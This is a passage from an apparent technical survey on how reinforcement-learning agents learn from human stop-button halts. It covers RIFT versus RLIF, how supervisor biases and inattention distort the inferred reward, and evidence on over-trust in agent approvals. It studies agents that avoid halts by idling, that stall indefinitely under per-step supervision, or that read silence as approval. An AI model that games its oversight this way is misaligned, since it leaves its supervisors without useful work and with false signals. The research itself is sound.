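| Ainsworth and colleagues | Ends the run with no further reward | A task reward |
| Spencer and colleagues | Constrains the estimated value | The expert's corrective actions |
| Poletti and colleagues | Provides evidence about hidden dangers | A task reward |
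| Wu and colleagues | Adds a penalty | A task reward and the person's actions |
| Luo and colleagues | Gives −1 | Nothing, apart from optional starting data |

RLIF can therefore succeed only if the interventions contain enough information about the task. Even if a supervisor reliably steps in when the agent acts badly, the agent only has a reason to avoid bad actions, and it can do that without doing anything useful.

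### The set of policies that avoid halts

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work out exactly how much the halts leave undecided. They begin with the occupancy measure, which records how much of its time a policy spends taking each action in each state:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(s_t = s and a_t = a),

where the sum runs over all time steps from t = 0. The factor in front makes all the entries add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, the first step counts for 0.1, the second for 0.09 and the third for 0.081. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the edge of the rug on the third step and rolls onto it in half of its runs. The entry for "at the edge, cross" is then 0.5 × 0.081, or about 0.04.

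Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor halts the agent when it takes action a in state s. The halt rate is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a).

The halt rate is linear in d, because each state-action pair contributes in proportion to the time the agent spends on it. If the robot tosses a coin before each run to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure and halt rate are the averages of theirs. This linearity depends on φ staying fixed. If the supervisor grows more lenient as she comes to trust the robot, φ changes with the policy and the halt rate is no longer linear.

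When there are finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat sides, usually in many dimensions. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum on a face, which may be a corner, an edge or a larger flat side. The policies with the lowest possible halt rate therefore correspond to a face, and the halts give the agent no reason to prefer one point on it to another.

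In the rug example, suppose "severe" is true and the robot makes one decision, at the edge of the rug. Crossing is worth −2, standing still is worth 0 and the detour is worth 1.5. With only one decision, the occupancy measure is the probability of each option, so the polytope is a triangle with one option at each corner. If the supervisor halts the robot whenever it tries to cross and at no other time, the halt rate equals the probability of crossing. That rate is zero everywhere on the side of the triangle between standing still and the detour, so a robot that delivers every parcel and a robot that never moves are equally good at avoiding halts.

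Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the halts are by how much the true reward can vary across this face:

spread = max Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) · r(s, a),

where d and d′ may be any two points on the face and r is the true reward, which the agent doesn't know. In the rug example the spread is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. If the spread is small, every policy with the minimum halt rate is close to the best of them, and it hardly matters which one the agent learns. If it is large, the agent may learn a policy that the supervisor never halts and that is of no use to her.

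At one extreme, every state has a single best action and the supervisor halts the agent whenever it does anything else. The face is then a single point, the best policy, and the spread is zero. At the other extreme, she halts the agent only for one bad action in one state. Nearly every policy that avoids that action remains on the face, however badly it does the rest of the task.

A person with a stop button is probably closer to the second extreme. The halts would single out the detour only if the supervisor also pressed the button when the robot was standing still, which would do no more than send the robot a message.

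A supervisor who judges one action at a time can also miss a robot that keeps putting off its task. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of the detour by 1%. A robot that takes the detour immediately gets 1.5, and one that waits a step first gets 1.485. Under the action-shortfall rule, the supervisor compares only these two values. The difference of 0.015 is below her threshold of 0.1, so she doesn't intervene. She faces the same comparison at the next step, so the robot can wait forever without being halted.

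Avoiding halts rules out slightly more than the actions that trigger them directly. The robot may not be halted for turning into a narrow passage that leads only to the rug, but it will be halted later. Pronovost and colleagues show that when some policy avoids all halts, the face consists of all the policies that use only actions from which the agent can still avoid every halt. Something other than the halts has to determine which of those actions the agent takes.

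### Keeping the agent near a prior policy

RLIF uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions. When the bonus is very small, the agent picks the most varied of the policies that minimise halts. Pronovost and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary maximum-entropy learning with a reward of zero for everything that doesn't lead to a halt. At the rug, such a robot stands still half the time and takes the detour half the time, which is worth 0.75 on average.

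Their alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, for instance from imitating demonstrations. It then maximises

E[Σ γᵗ · (−φ(s_t, a_t) − ω · D(π(s_t) ‖ π₀(s_t)))].

The first term penalises halts. In the second, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities in a state have moved from those of the prior policy, and ω sets how strongly the agent holds to the prior policy. The training takes five steps:

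1. The agent runs its current policy until the supervisor halts it or the run ends.
2. The algorithm labels the step that triggered a halt −1 and every other step 0.
3. After enough runs, the algorithm updates the policy to earn more of this reward while staying close to the prior policy.
4. The agent runs the new policy and collects more halts.
5. The designer ends the training when the policy is good enough, for example when the halt rate falls below a chosen level.

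Suppose the delivery robot's prior policy crosses the rug 50% of the time, stands still 10% of the time and takes the detour 40% of the time. This policy is worth −0.4 on average. With a very small ω, RIFT removes the crossing and keeps the other two options in their old proportions. The robot then takes the detour 80% of the time, which raises the average to 1.2. With ω = 1, it would still cross the rug 27% of the time.

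The result depends on the prior policy. If the robot had originally stood still 40% of the time and taken the detour 10% of the time, RIFT would make it stand still in 80% of its runs. Its average would be 0.3, worse than the 0.75 of the robot that chooses at random.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that, when the optimisation succeeds, RIFT lowers the halt rate of any prior policy that hasn't already reached the minimum. RLIF has no such guarantee, because too large a bonus for variety can raise the halt rate. But a lower halt rate isn't always an improvement. Suppose crossing is worth 2, the detour 4 and standing still 0, and the supervisor halts the crossing because it is worth so much less than the detour. A prior policy that crosses 90% of the time, stands still 8% of the time and takes the detour 2% of the time earns 1.88 on average. After RIFT removes the crossing, the robot stands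 still in 80% of its runs and earns 0.8 on average.

How the algorithm treats the end of a run also matters. Ainsworth and colleagues treat a halt as the end of the run, with no reward after it. RIFT treats it as a break in the recording and still counts the estimated value of the state that would have come next. When Pronovost and colleagues treated halts as true endings and set the penalty to zero, the agent still learned to avoid them, and its success rate fell sharply. Losing all future reward was enough of a penalty to outweigh the prior policy.

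### The lander that stayed in the air

The main experiments use Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which an agent must use a small spacecraft's engines to set it down on a landing area. In one version, a simulated supervisor halts the lander when it descends too fast near the ground. Agents trained with RLIF and RIFT both learned to avoid these halts, but the RLIF agents did so by staying away from the ground, while the RIFT agents landed.

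RIFT can go wrong in the same way. When the supervisor halted the lander for problems with its horizontal motion but not for its speed of descent, some of the agents trained with RIFT crashed into the ground, which the halts had never penalised. In a different test, the supervisor's rule was so strict that it would have halted the expert's landings. RIFT then produced slower landings than both the expert and the prior policy, and some landers missed and circled back for a second attempt.

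The researchers also tested late and unreliable halts. In these runs the supervisor follows the action-shortfall rule, with the best action as her alternative. Their version of RLIF uses the same training, but with ω set to zero. The table gives the share of successful landings.

| Condition | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay or errors | 0.62–0.66 | 0.99 |
| Halts arrive 8 steps late | 0.27 | 1.00 |
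| Halts arrive 32 steps late | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Halts arrive 64 steps late | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Supervisor misses 80% of the steps she should halt | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Supervisor misses 99% of the steps she should halt | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 90% chance of a false halt in a typical run | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 98% chance of a false halt in a typical run | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| 99% chance of a false halt in a typical run | 0.59 | 0.61 |

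RLIF's results vary widely between runs, with margins of error often around 0.2, so its smaller ups and downs may be chance, but the effect of a long delay is much larger than that. Delay hardly affects RIFT, probably because the prior policy already contains much of what the agent needs to know about landing. A late halt also still marks the run as bad, since the supervisor halts the final step if the run ends before the delay is over.

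False halts do more damage than missed ones. A missed halt only weakens the average penalty, but a false halt ends the run, so the agent never sees what would have come next. Pronovost and colleagues write that RIFT keeps a statistically significant advantage even with very frequent false halts. At a 99% chance of a false halt, however, the two methods perform almost equally, with a difference far smaller than either margin of error.

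They also constructed a case in which their method should fail. They trained a prior policy from scratch on the halt penalty alone, so it contained no information about landing beyond what the halts provided. This policy landed successfully in nearly half of its runs, and further training with RIFT made no meaningful difference. More generally, they prove that no rule for choosing a policy from the face works for every task. If the face contains at least two points, then whichever point the rule selects, another point is better under some reward function.

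The researchers simulated all the supervisors in these experiments because it is difficult to control how informative a real person's halts are. In most of the experiments, the supervisor judged the agent against an optimal policy, and the prior policies came from imitating that same policy, so the demonstrations and the halts favored the same behavior. A real robot might learn from one person's demonstrations and then work under another person who wants something different. Staying close to the prior policy could then preserve habits that the second person dislikes but seldom bothers to halt.

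### Fewer halts, less evidence

An agent that learns to avoid halts also changes the data it will learn from next. Saunders and colleagues measured this in Pong. They estimate the time a person must spend watching as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

The person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed about 120 examples of these attempts. That comes to nearly four and a half hours of the person's time. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in every 100,000 observations. At that rate from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

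An agent that learns quickly can therefore prolong its supervisor's work if the designer also wants to train a blocker. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that explore aggressively at first, so that they run into many catastrophes while the supervisor is there to block them. They also suggest training an agent in simulation to seek catastrophes out. The supervisor could then rest whenever the agent was far from danger. Keeping old examples helps reduce forgetting, so Xu and colleagues store dangerous experiences separately from safe ones.

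The lack of halts can also make an early mistake permanent. Suppose "mild" is true in the original rug example, where the robot can only cross or stand still. The supervisor has a 12% chance of halting the robot by mistake on its first approach. If she does, the robot assigns probability 0.881 to "severe" and values crossing at about −1.5, so it stops trying to cross. It then gets no more evidence about her preference, so its belief stays at 0.881 and it loses a delivery worth 2 every day. If it approached the rug again, she would most likely not halt it, and that would correct its belief.

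A later absence of halts is also hard to interpret because different behaviours can produce it. Suppose the supervisor halts a robot on most of its early approaches to the rug and then not once in a hundred days. The robot may have learned the detour, or it may be parked in the corridor. If she halts only crossings, the halt rate is zero either way, and another hundred days without a halt won't distinguish the two. She would have to check whether the parcels arrived. Pronovost and colleagues make an equivalent check in their experiments by running each trained policy without the supervisor and recording its success rate separately from its halt rate.

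## How myopia, optimism and other biases distort the inferred reward

The rationality coefficient β accounts for a supervisor who sometimes picks the worse option by accident, but not for one who always gives too little weight to later consequences or always expects things to turn out well. These biases push her errors in the same direction every time, and a robot that doesn't model them will attribute the errors to her preferences.

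### The Bellman equation and its biased versions

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, define biases as changes to the Bellman equation, the standard description of planning without mistakes:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)].

The sum is over every state s′ that could follow action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each. The value of a state is therefore the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes of the best available action. Since V appears on both sides, a planner can set every value to zero and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

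Chan and colleagues change one part of the equation at a time. A biased person still plans, but with a distorted view of the problem.

Myopia lowers the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 60% of its size. With γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.5%, and with γ = 0, only the next step matters. In another version of myopia, the person applies the equation only h times, so she counts rewards within h steps in full and ignores the rest.

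Optimism and pessimism change the probabilities:

P̃(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(ω · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]).

Here ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The supervisor overestimates the chance of good outcomes when ω is positive and of bad outcomes when ω is negative. When ω = 0, she uses the true probabilities. In the earlier example, the crossing was worth 2, with a 10% chance of an accident worth −30. With ω = 0.05, the supervisor thinks the chance of an accident is 2.2%, and with β = 1 she halts the robot 21% of the time instead of 77%.

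Extremal bias replaces the sum of present and future reward with something closer to the best single moment. Ghosal and colleagues, who reuse the idea, replace the bracket in the Bellman equation with

max{ r(s, a), (1 − α) · r(s, a) + α · V(s′) }.

The value of a course of action is the highest reward at any point along it when α = 1, and the reward for the next step when α = 0.

Chan and colleagues also define several other biases:

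| Bias | Change to the equation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n and rescales | With n above 1, the likeliest outcome looks nearly certain |
| Prospect bias | Replaces a gain r with ln(1 + r) and a loss with −c · ln(1 + \|r\|) | With a large c, losses matter more than gains |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Divides r + V(s′) by 1 + k · V(s′) | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

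The robot models a bias in the supervisor's halts by replacing G, the value of carrying on, with the supervisor's distorted estimate of it. The rest of the halt likelihood stays the same.

### A supervisor who sees only the next step

Suppose the supervisor at the rug has γ = 0, so she sees the robot roll onto the rug but gives no weight to the delivery that follows. To her, carrying on is worth −5 under "severe" and −1 under "mild". With β = 1, she halts the robot with probability 0.993 under "severe" and 0.731 under "mild". A halt is only weak evidence for "severe", because she would probably press the button either way. Starting from even odds, the robot's belief in "severe" should rise only to 0.576. A robot that assumes she has foresight raises it to 0.881.

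The error grows with repeated passes. Suppose "mild" is true and the supervisor halts the robot on seven of ten passes, about what her probabilities predict. A robot that assumes foresight adds 2 to the log-odds for each halt and subtracts 2 for each silence. It ends with log-odds of 8, or about 3,000 to 1 in favour of "severe". A robot with the right model, given the same ten passes, adds only 0.31 for each halt and subtracts 3.69 for each silence, because a short-sighted supervisor who cared a lot about the rug would let the robot pass less than 1% of the time. It ends at about 7,600 to 1 in favour of "mild".

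Milder myopia can have a similar effect. If the delivery comes four steps after the rug, the supervisor values it at 3γ⁴. Under "mild", she prefers a halt when that value is less than the crossing's penalty of 1, or when γ is below about 0.76.

When the penalty comes late, myopia has the opposite effect. Suppose the robot can make the delivery on the next step but then has to cross the rug on its way back. The short-sighted supervisor sees only the 3 points for the delivery, so she halts the robot 4.7% of the time under either hypothesis. If she doesn't halt it, the robot should stay at even odds, but a robot that assumes she looks ahead lowers its belief in "severe" to 0.119. After a few trips without a halt, it will be confident that she doesn't mind it crossing the rug, even though she may mind a great deal. A designer who knows only that the supervisor is short-sighted therefore can't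 correct for it by discounting all her halts, because the right correction depends on when the penalties arrive.

### A supervisor who expects the robot to swerve

An optimistic supervisor might think the robot has an even chance of swerving round the rug and making the delivery without penalty, for a reward of 3, when in fact it will cross the rug. She values letting it carry on at 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5 under "severe" and at 2.5 under "mild", so she halts it with probability 0.378 under "severe" and 0.076 under "mild".

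The robot interprets this supervisor's halts almost correctly. One halt should raise its belief in "severe" to 0.833, close to the usual 0.881. It misreads her silence more seriously. Silence should lower the belief only to 0.40, but a robot that assumes she knows what it will do lowers it to 0.119. It then becomes confident that crossing is fine, when she may have stayed silent only out of optimism.

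If "severe" is true, she halts the robot on about four passes in ten. A robot whose model leaves out her bias ends up at 55 to 1 in favour of "mild", while one with the right model ends up at 57 to 1 in favour of "severe". This assumes that she stays equally hopeful after watching the robot cross six times. A real supervisor would probably learn from those crossings, but the rug would already be damaged by then.

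The swerve is also a simplification because Chan and colleagues' formula multiplies probabilities, so it can't make someone believe in an outcome whose true probability is zero. The formula also makes supervisors more optimistic when more is at stake. Suppose the robot swerves 10% of the time and ω is 0.5. The supervisor then puts the chance of a swerve at 58% under "severe" but only 15% under "mild". The formula favours a good outcome more when the alternative is worse, so the supervisors who most need to press the button are also the most confident that the robot will swerve.

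A pessimistic supervisor errs the other way. If she is sure that the robot will drop the parcel before it reaches the desk, she values carrying on at −5 under "severe" and −1 under "mild". The short-sighted supervisor assigns the same values, so the two will halt the robot equally often at the rug, and an observer cannot tell them apart from halts there, however many there are.

Optimism about outcomes distorts feedback only when the supervisor has to predict something. Ghosal and colleagues point out that beliefs about what might happen play no role when someone compares two trajectories that have already happened. If the robot shows its optimistic supervisor a recording of a full crossing and one of standing still, she can see whether it swerved instead of hoping it will, so the ordinary formula can be applied to her answer. A halt normally requires a prediction because it is meant to stop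 something that hasn't happened yet. Showing the outcome doesn't necessarily correct myopia, though, since she may still give too little weight to the last part of the recording. Ghosal and colleagues simulate short-sighted comparisons this way, by discounting the later rewards in a finished trajectory, and they treat short-sighted halts similarly.

### The best moment and the worst moment

With extremal bias at full strength, the supervisor values the crossing only by its best moment, the delivery, which has a reward of 3. She ignores the damage to the rug and halts the robot 4.7% of the time under either hypothesis, so neither a halt nor silence provides evidence about the rug. At α = 0.5, the damage affects her valuation, and the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269.

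Chan and colleagues motivate this bias with evidence that people sometimes judge an experience by its most intense moment and neglect how long it lasts. Their formula uses the highest reward, but the most intense moment at the rug is surely the damage, at least for someone who treasures the rug. A supervisor who judged the crossing by its lowest reward would value it at −5 or −1 and behave exactly like the short-sighted one. This bias can therefore lead to too many halts or too few, depending on whether she focuses on the lowest or the highest reward.

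### A supervisor who isn't watching

An inattentive supervisor may still have good judgement. Suppose she watches a random half of the robot's approaches and follows the usual formula when she is watching. This halves the probability of a halt under both hypotheses, to 0.440 and 0.060. Their ratio is unchanged, so a halt still raises the robot's belief in "severe" to 0.881. But silence now has probability 0.560 under "severe" and 0.940 under "mild", so it should leave the belief at 0.37, not the 0.119 that would be right if she watched every approach.

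If her attention comes and goes in long stretches, silences are even weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that she is away for the whole afternoon. One silence still lowers the belief in "severe" to 0.37, but ten in a row leave it at 0.44. The long run suggests that she is away, much as the unbroken run of halts in the earlier example suggested a wet floor.

### Why more halts don't correct the error

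Random mistakes average out over many signals if the robot has the right β, but a systematic bias doesn't. The robot in the rug example expects halts on 88% of its approaches if "severe" is true and 12% if "mild" is true. If it keeps approaching the rug, it will eventually settle on "severe" if the supervisor halts it more than half the time, and on "mild" if the supervisor halts it less than half the time.

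| Supervisor | Halt rate, "severe" | Halt rate, "mild" | Correct belief in "severe" after a halt | Correct belief after silence | Final belief of a robot that assumes no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.119 | The truth |
| Sees only the next step | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.576 | 0.024 | "Severe" in either case |
| Expects a swerve half the time | 0.378 | 0.076 | 0.833 | 0.402 | "Mild" in either case |
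| Counts only the best moment | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.500 | "Mild" in either case |
| Watches half the time | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.881 | 0.373 | "Mild" in either case |

For each biased supervisor, the last column is the same whichever hypothesis is true. The robot would therefore reach the same conclusion whatever the supervisor wanted, and would grow more certain of it with every pass. Some biases are too weak to do this. A supervisor who watches 60% of the approaches will halt the robot 53% of the time under "severe", so the robot will still infer the true hypothesis eventually, though much more slowly than it should.

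Which error is worse depends on how the robot acts on it. A robot that wrongly infers "severe" stands still and loses a delivery worth 2. If it wrongly infers "mild", it crosses a treasured rug and also loses 2, but in practice damage to the rug is usually harder to undo than a missed delivery.

In *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, Evans explains how biases can distort the preferences a learner infers from demonstrations. His example is a person who smokes every week but wishes to quit. A learner that assumes near-optimal behaviour will treat each cigarette as further evidence that the person wants to smoke. Evans notes that such inferences can be arbitrarily mistaken even in simple problems of temptation and procrastination, but that a learner with a suitably modified model can recover the person's true preferences.

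### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that a robot can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one if it knows the bias, the opposite of what they had expected. The simulated people acted in small random decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions, while the robot watched and tried to work out which of 64 reward functions a person had. When the robot knew the exact bias, every type except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the robot learned more from 30 steps of behaviour than from 30 steps by a perfectly rational person, and it learned the most from strong optimism.

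This happens because rational people with different preferences often do the same thing. In a simulated driving task, a car had to merge into a lane between two others, and the robot had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way with every weight, so the robot learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if she cared less about speed, but overtook by going off the road if she cared a lot. Because her worse driving varied with her preferences, it gave the robot about one bit of information out of a possible two.

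In the rug example, the biases in the table mostly make halts less informative, because "severe" and "mild" call for opposite responses. An unbiased supervisor's response yields 0.47 bits on average, compared with 0.13 from the short-sighted supervisor and 0.10 from the optimist, even if the robot models both biases correctly. But suppose the parcel is urgent medicine worth 10. An unbiased supervisor will nearly always let the robot cross, whether or not she treasures the rug, so her response yields only 0.003 bits. The short-sighted supervisor still ignores the delivery, so her response yields 0.13 bits, over 40 times as much. The robot doesn't need this information about the rug to deliver the medicine, but could use it the next day when the parcel is a catalogue.

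The benefit depends on the robot having the right model. When Chan and colleagues' robot assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, in one of their grid worlds, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't consider another one further away. A robot that assumes she plans far ahead concludes that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one.

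A rough model of the bias may be enough to avoid the worst errors. In many of the simulations, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a robot that mistook one form of myopia for the other, treating a short planning horizon as a low discount factor or the reverse. Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them.

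I would hesitate to have a supervisor press a stop button too early or too late on purpose. The people studied were simulated, each with one known bias, and deliberate mistiming gives up some of the protection the button is meant to provide.

### False beliefs about the ground

The examples above all assume that a supervisor's beliefs about the world affect when she presses the button. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested this assumption with 211 people, most of them students. Participants helped plan routes for a character called Elfie, who had to reach a cookie on a grid without falling into holes. They never saw Elfie move, so they couldn't learn from experience whether a route was safe.

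Each participant saw maps with either dry grass or ice, and then read either that the ground was stable and the edges were completely safe, or that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone had the same goal. Participants then rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the edge, and gave three kinds of feedback in random order by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and playing an "off game".

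In the off game, participants placed up to five obstacles on a planned route. Elfie kept the route up to the obstacle and made a new plan from there. This gives people more control than a plain halt, because a well-placed obstacle can steer the next plan. The game took more than five minutes on average, longer than the other two.

For each kind of feedback, Shaheen and colleagues measured whether people's choices were closer to the best route for slippery ground or for stable ground. They then estimated how much of the description's effect came from changing people's beliefs about slipping. The figures are in standard deviations.

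| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in perceived risk after the "stable" description | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Drop in cautious feedback through perceived risk | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Further drop in cautious feedback by other routes | 0.48 | 0.66 |

A robot that assumed everyone knew what the ground was really like would attribute these differences to what people want. It might conclude that people who had read about slippery tiles dislike walking near edges, when they only wanted Elfie to survive.

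The evidence that the descriptions had an effect is stronger than the evidence that beliefs explain it. Shaheen and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random but could only measure beliefs, which they did with a single rating. On ice, that rating accounted for only about a third of the effect. Some participants may have taken the description as a hint about what the researchers wanted, although it described the ground and gave no instructions. Whether the descriptions worked through beliefs or as hints, the difference wouldn't reflect a preference, since the goal never changed.

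The study found no detectable difference between the three kinds of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues' point that beliefs about outcomes don't matter in comparisons applies to trajectories that have already taken place. Shaheen's participants compared plans, so they still had to guess whether Elfie would slip. To get around a supervisor's false beliefs, a robot therefore has to show her what happened, since switching from a stop button to a comparison of two plans won't help.

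Letting the supervisor watch the robot work might correct her beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let it try. If she wrongly thinks that the robot's wheels will tear the rug, she will stop it at the edge every time and never see it cross without damage. Her halts then reinforce the robot's false conclusion about what she wants, and if the robot learns to avoid the rug, she has no chance to discover her mistake.

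Beliefs about the robot itself can have a similar effect. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people's preferences between an agent's behaviours depend partly on what they think the agent can do. Gong and Zhang, in *What Is It You Really Want of Me*, found that earlier methods could completely misread the preferences of people whose expectations came from a robot's appearance. In an example from *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a person misunderstands some of the code she is evaluating, and a reward function that favours security holes fits her feedback just as well as the true one does.

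### Over-trust and missed stops

Research on automation gives good reason to expect supervisors to miss things. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) draws on two classic papers. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while their skill at it declines. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) described how people come to trust automation too much and stop checking it.

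Over-trust and inattention both make a supervisor's silence less informative, but they need different remedies. An over-trusting supervisor may be watching closely and still expect the robot to swerve, so a clear display of its planned route would help her. The display would not help a supervisor who is reading her mail instead of watching.

Claude Code, a programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, so a user's approval is more deliberate than silence. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Hyrax, a site that reported on the change, describes a more direct test in which human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5%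 after 50 or more requests. These figures call for some caution because they are second-hand and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check.

If these estimates are roughly right, an approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and users block 13.6% of the dangerous ones and none of the others. After an approval, the chance that the command is dangerous falls from 1% to 0.87%. Late in a long session, when users block fewer of the dangerous commands, it falls only to 0.95%.

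Some people choose not to watch an agent while it works. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 69.2% of respondents said that they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. But 52.3% said that they check the result after the agent has finished, and 40.2% let it run with little monitoring. These groups overlap, so the same person may watch one task closely and ignore the next. Participants also tended to step back as their confidence in the agent grew. When an agent has been doing well, the absence of a halt signal is therefore weaker evidence of approval, because people are watching less. An agent that gives every such absence equal weight will become too confident that people approve of its behavior.

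Even an attentive supervisor may not press the stop button. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) points out that an emergency stop can mean a costly interruption and a slow restart, so people tend to let the process run. A slow restart, like a hard-to-reach button, makes silence weaker evidence that the supervisor approves.

People can also miss a problem because they are watching the agent closely. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 user study, people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as misleading default options. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when they supervised an agent. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent acted as it did.

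Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives a mathematical account of this problem for comparisons. The log-odds that a person picks one option over another are

η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that she would see if she thought it through. Here β measures how much attention that particular comparison gets, and η is a default tendency, such as favouring the first option on the list. An even split between two options may mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that people rarely notice. A learner that assumes the same β everywhere can't tell these cases apart.

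Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people judge every pair correctly. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. A's advantages are hard to see, so only 52.5% of people pick it over B, and the same share pick it over C. B's advantage over C is obvious, and 73% of people pick B. If each pair comes up equally often, B wins more comparisons overall than A, so the standard model ranks B first. More answers of the same kind would make the ranking more precise but would not correct it.

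Xing's formula also applies to halts if Δ is the advantage of standing still over carrying on. The default η is then strongly negative, because a supervisor who doesn't notice a problem lets the robot continue. Suppose the damage to the rug is hard to see on her screen, so that η is −3 and β is 0.1. She halts the robot 5.7% of the time under "severe" and 3.9% under "mild". If she doesn't halt it, the robot's belief in "severe" falls from 0.5 to 0.495.

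Xing also shows that the number of comparisons a learner needs to tell which option is better grows with the inverse square of people's attention. If people are a tenth as attentive, the learner needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Giving people a clearer camera view of the rug would probably take less effort than collecting the extra comparisons.

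## Estimating and correcting for the supervisor's bias

A designer who suspects that a supervisor's halts are biased can correct for the bias in several ways, some of which assume much more about the supervisor than others. The method that assumes the least is to keep the Boltzmann model and replace the default β with a value measured from the supervisor's feedback.

### Measuring β with a known reward

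A halt rate doesn't reveal β by itself. A supervisor who halts the robot on 60% of its approaches may care a lot about the rug and press erratically, or she may press reliably and hardly mind either way. Ghosal and colleagues get round this by fixing the reward. In a calibration phase, they tell the person what to value, collect her feedback and choose the β that makes the feedback most probable:

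β̂ = arg max Σᵢ [β · r′(ψ(cᵢ)) − ln Σ exp(β · r′(ψ(c)))].

Here r′ is the known reward, the cᵢ are her choices, and the inner sum runs over every option c she had. The bracketed term is the logarithm of the Boltzmann probability of one choice.

Suppose the designer asks the supervisor to pretend that "severe" is true, so that crossing the rug is worth −2. She then halts the robot on 12 of 20 approaches. The formula reduces to

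β̂ = ½ · ln(12/8) ≈ 0.20.

Twenty answers leave β quite uncertain. The 95% interval for her halt rate is about 39% to 78%, which allows any β from 0 to about 0.64. Ghosal and colleagues also used 20 answers, five for each of four known rewards, but their estimates for simulated halts were off by only 0.05 on average. Their simulated people chose among many stopping times, which probably gives more information about β than choosing whether to press. When the simulated feedback was very noisy, a robot using the fitted β learned much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one given the true value.

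Real people have to pretend to have different preferences, and someone who treasures the rug can't easily press the button as if she didn't. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult, and suggest that a designer could instead fit β while averaging over the rewards the supervisor might have. A designer could also use a preference that everyone shares. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work by Milliken and Hollinger, who estimated people's expertise in a driving task using the fact that nobody wants to hit obstacles. Similarly, the supervisor could be shown simulated runs in which the robot heads for a staircase, though she may watch a staircase more carefully than a rug.

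An estimate can also go out of date. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assume that people follow a fixed policy. That assumption fails for the testers who blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A β measured in their first ten minutes would have been too high an hour later.

### Why a low estimate is usually safer

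If the designer can't measure β accurately, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low, and they support this with three propositions.

The first states that, for a flawless supervisor, no candidate reward function makes her choice more probable than the true one does, whatever β̂ the robot assumes. The proof seems to need a further assumption. If "severe" is true, a flawless supervisor halts the robot, but at β̂ = 1 that halt has a probability of almost 1 under "catastrophic" and only 0.881 under "severe". A weaker claim holds. Under the true reward function, her choice between halting and silence always has a probability of at least one half, so the true function becomes more probable relative to any candidate that ranks the two options the other way round.

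The second proposition is the point made earlier, that the robot becomes more confident as β̂ rises.

The third concerns mistakes. If she picks an option that is worse than the best one by Δ, the probability that the true reward function gives to her choice is at most

exp(−β̂ · Δ),

so it shrinks exponentially as β̂ rises.

Suppose "mild" is true and the robot has good reason to think so, assigning "severe" a probability of only 0.1. The supervisor then halts the robot by mistake.

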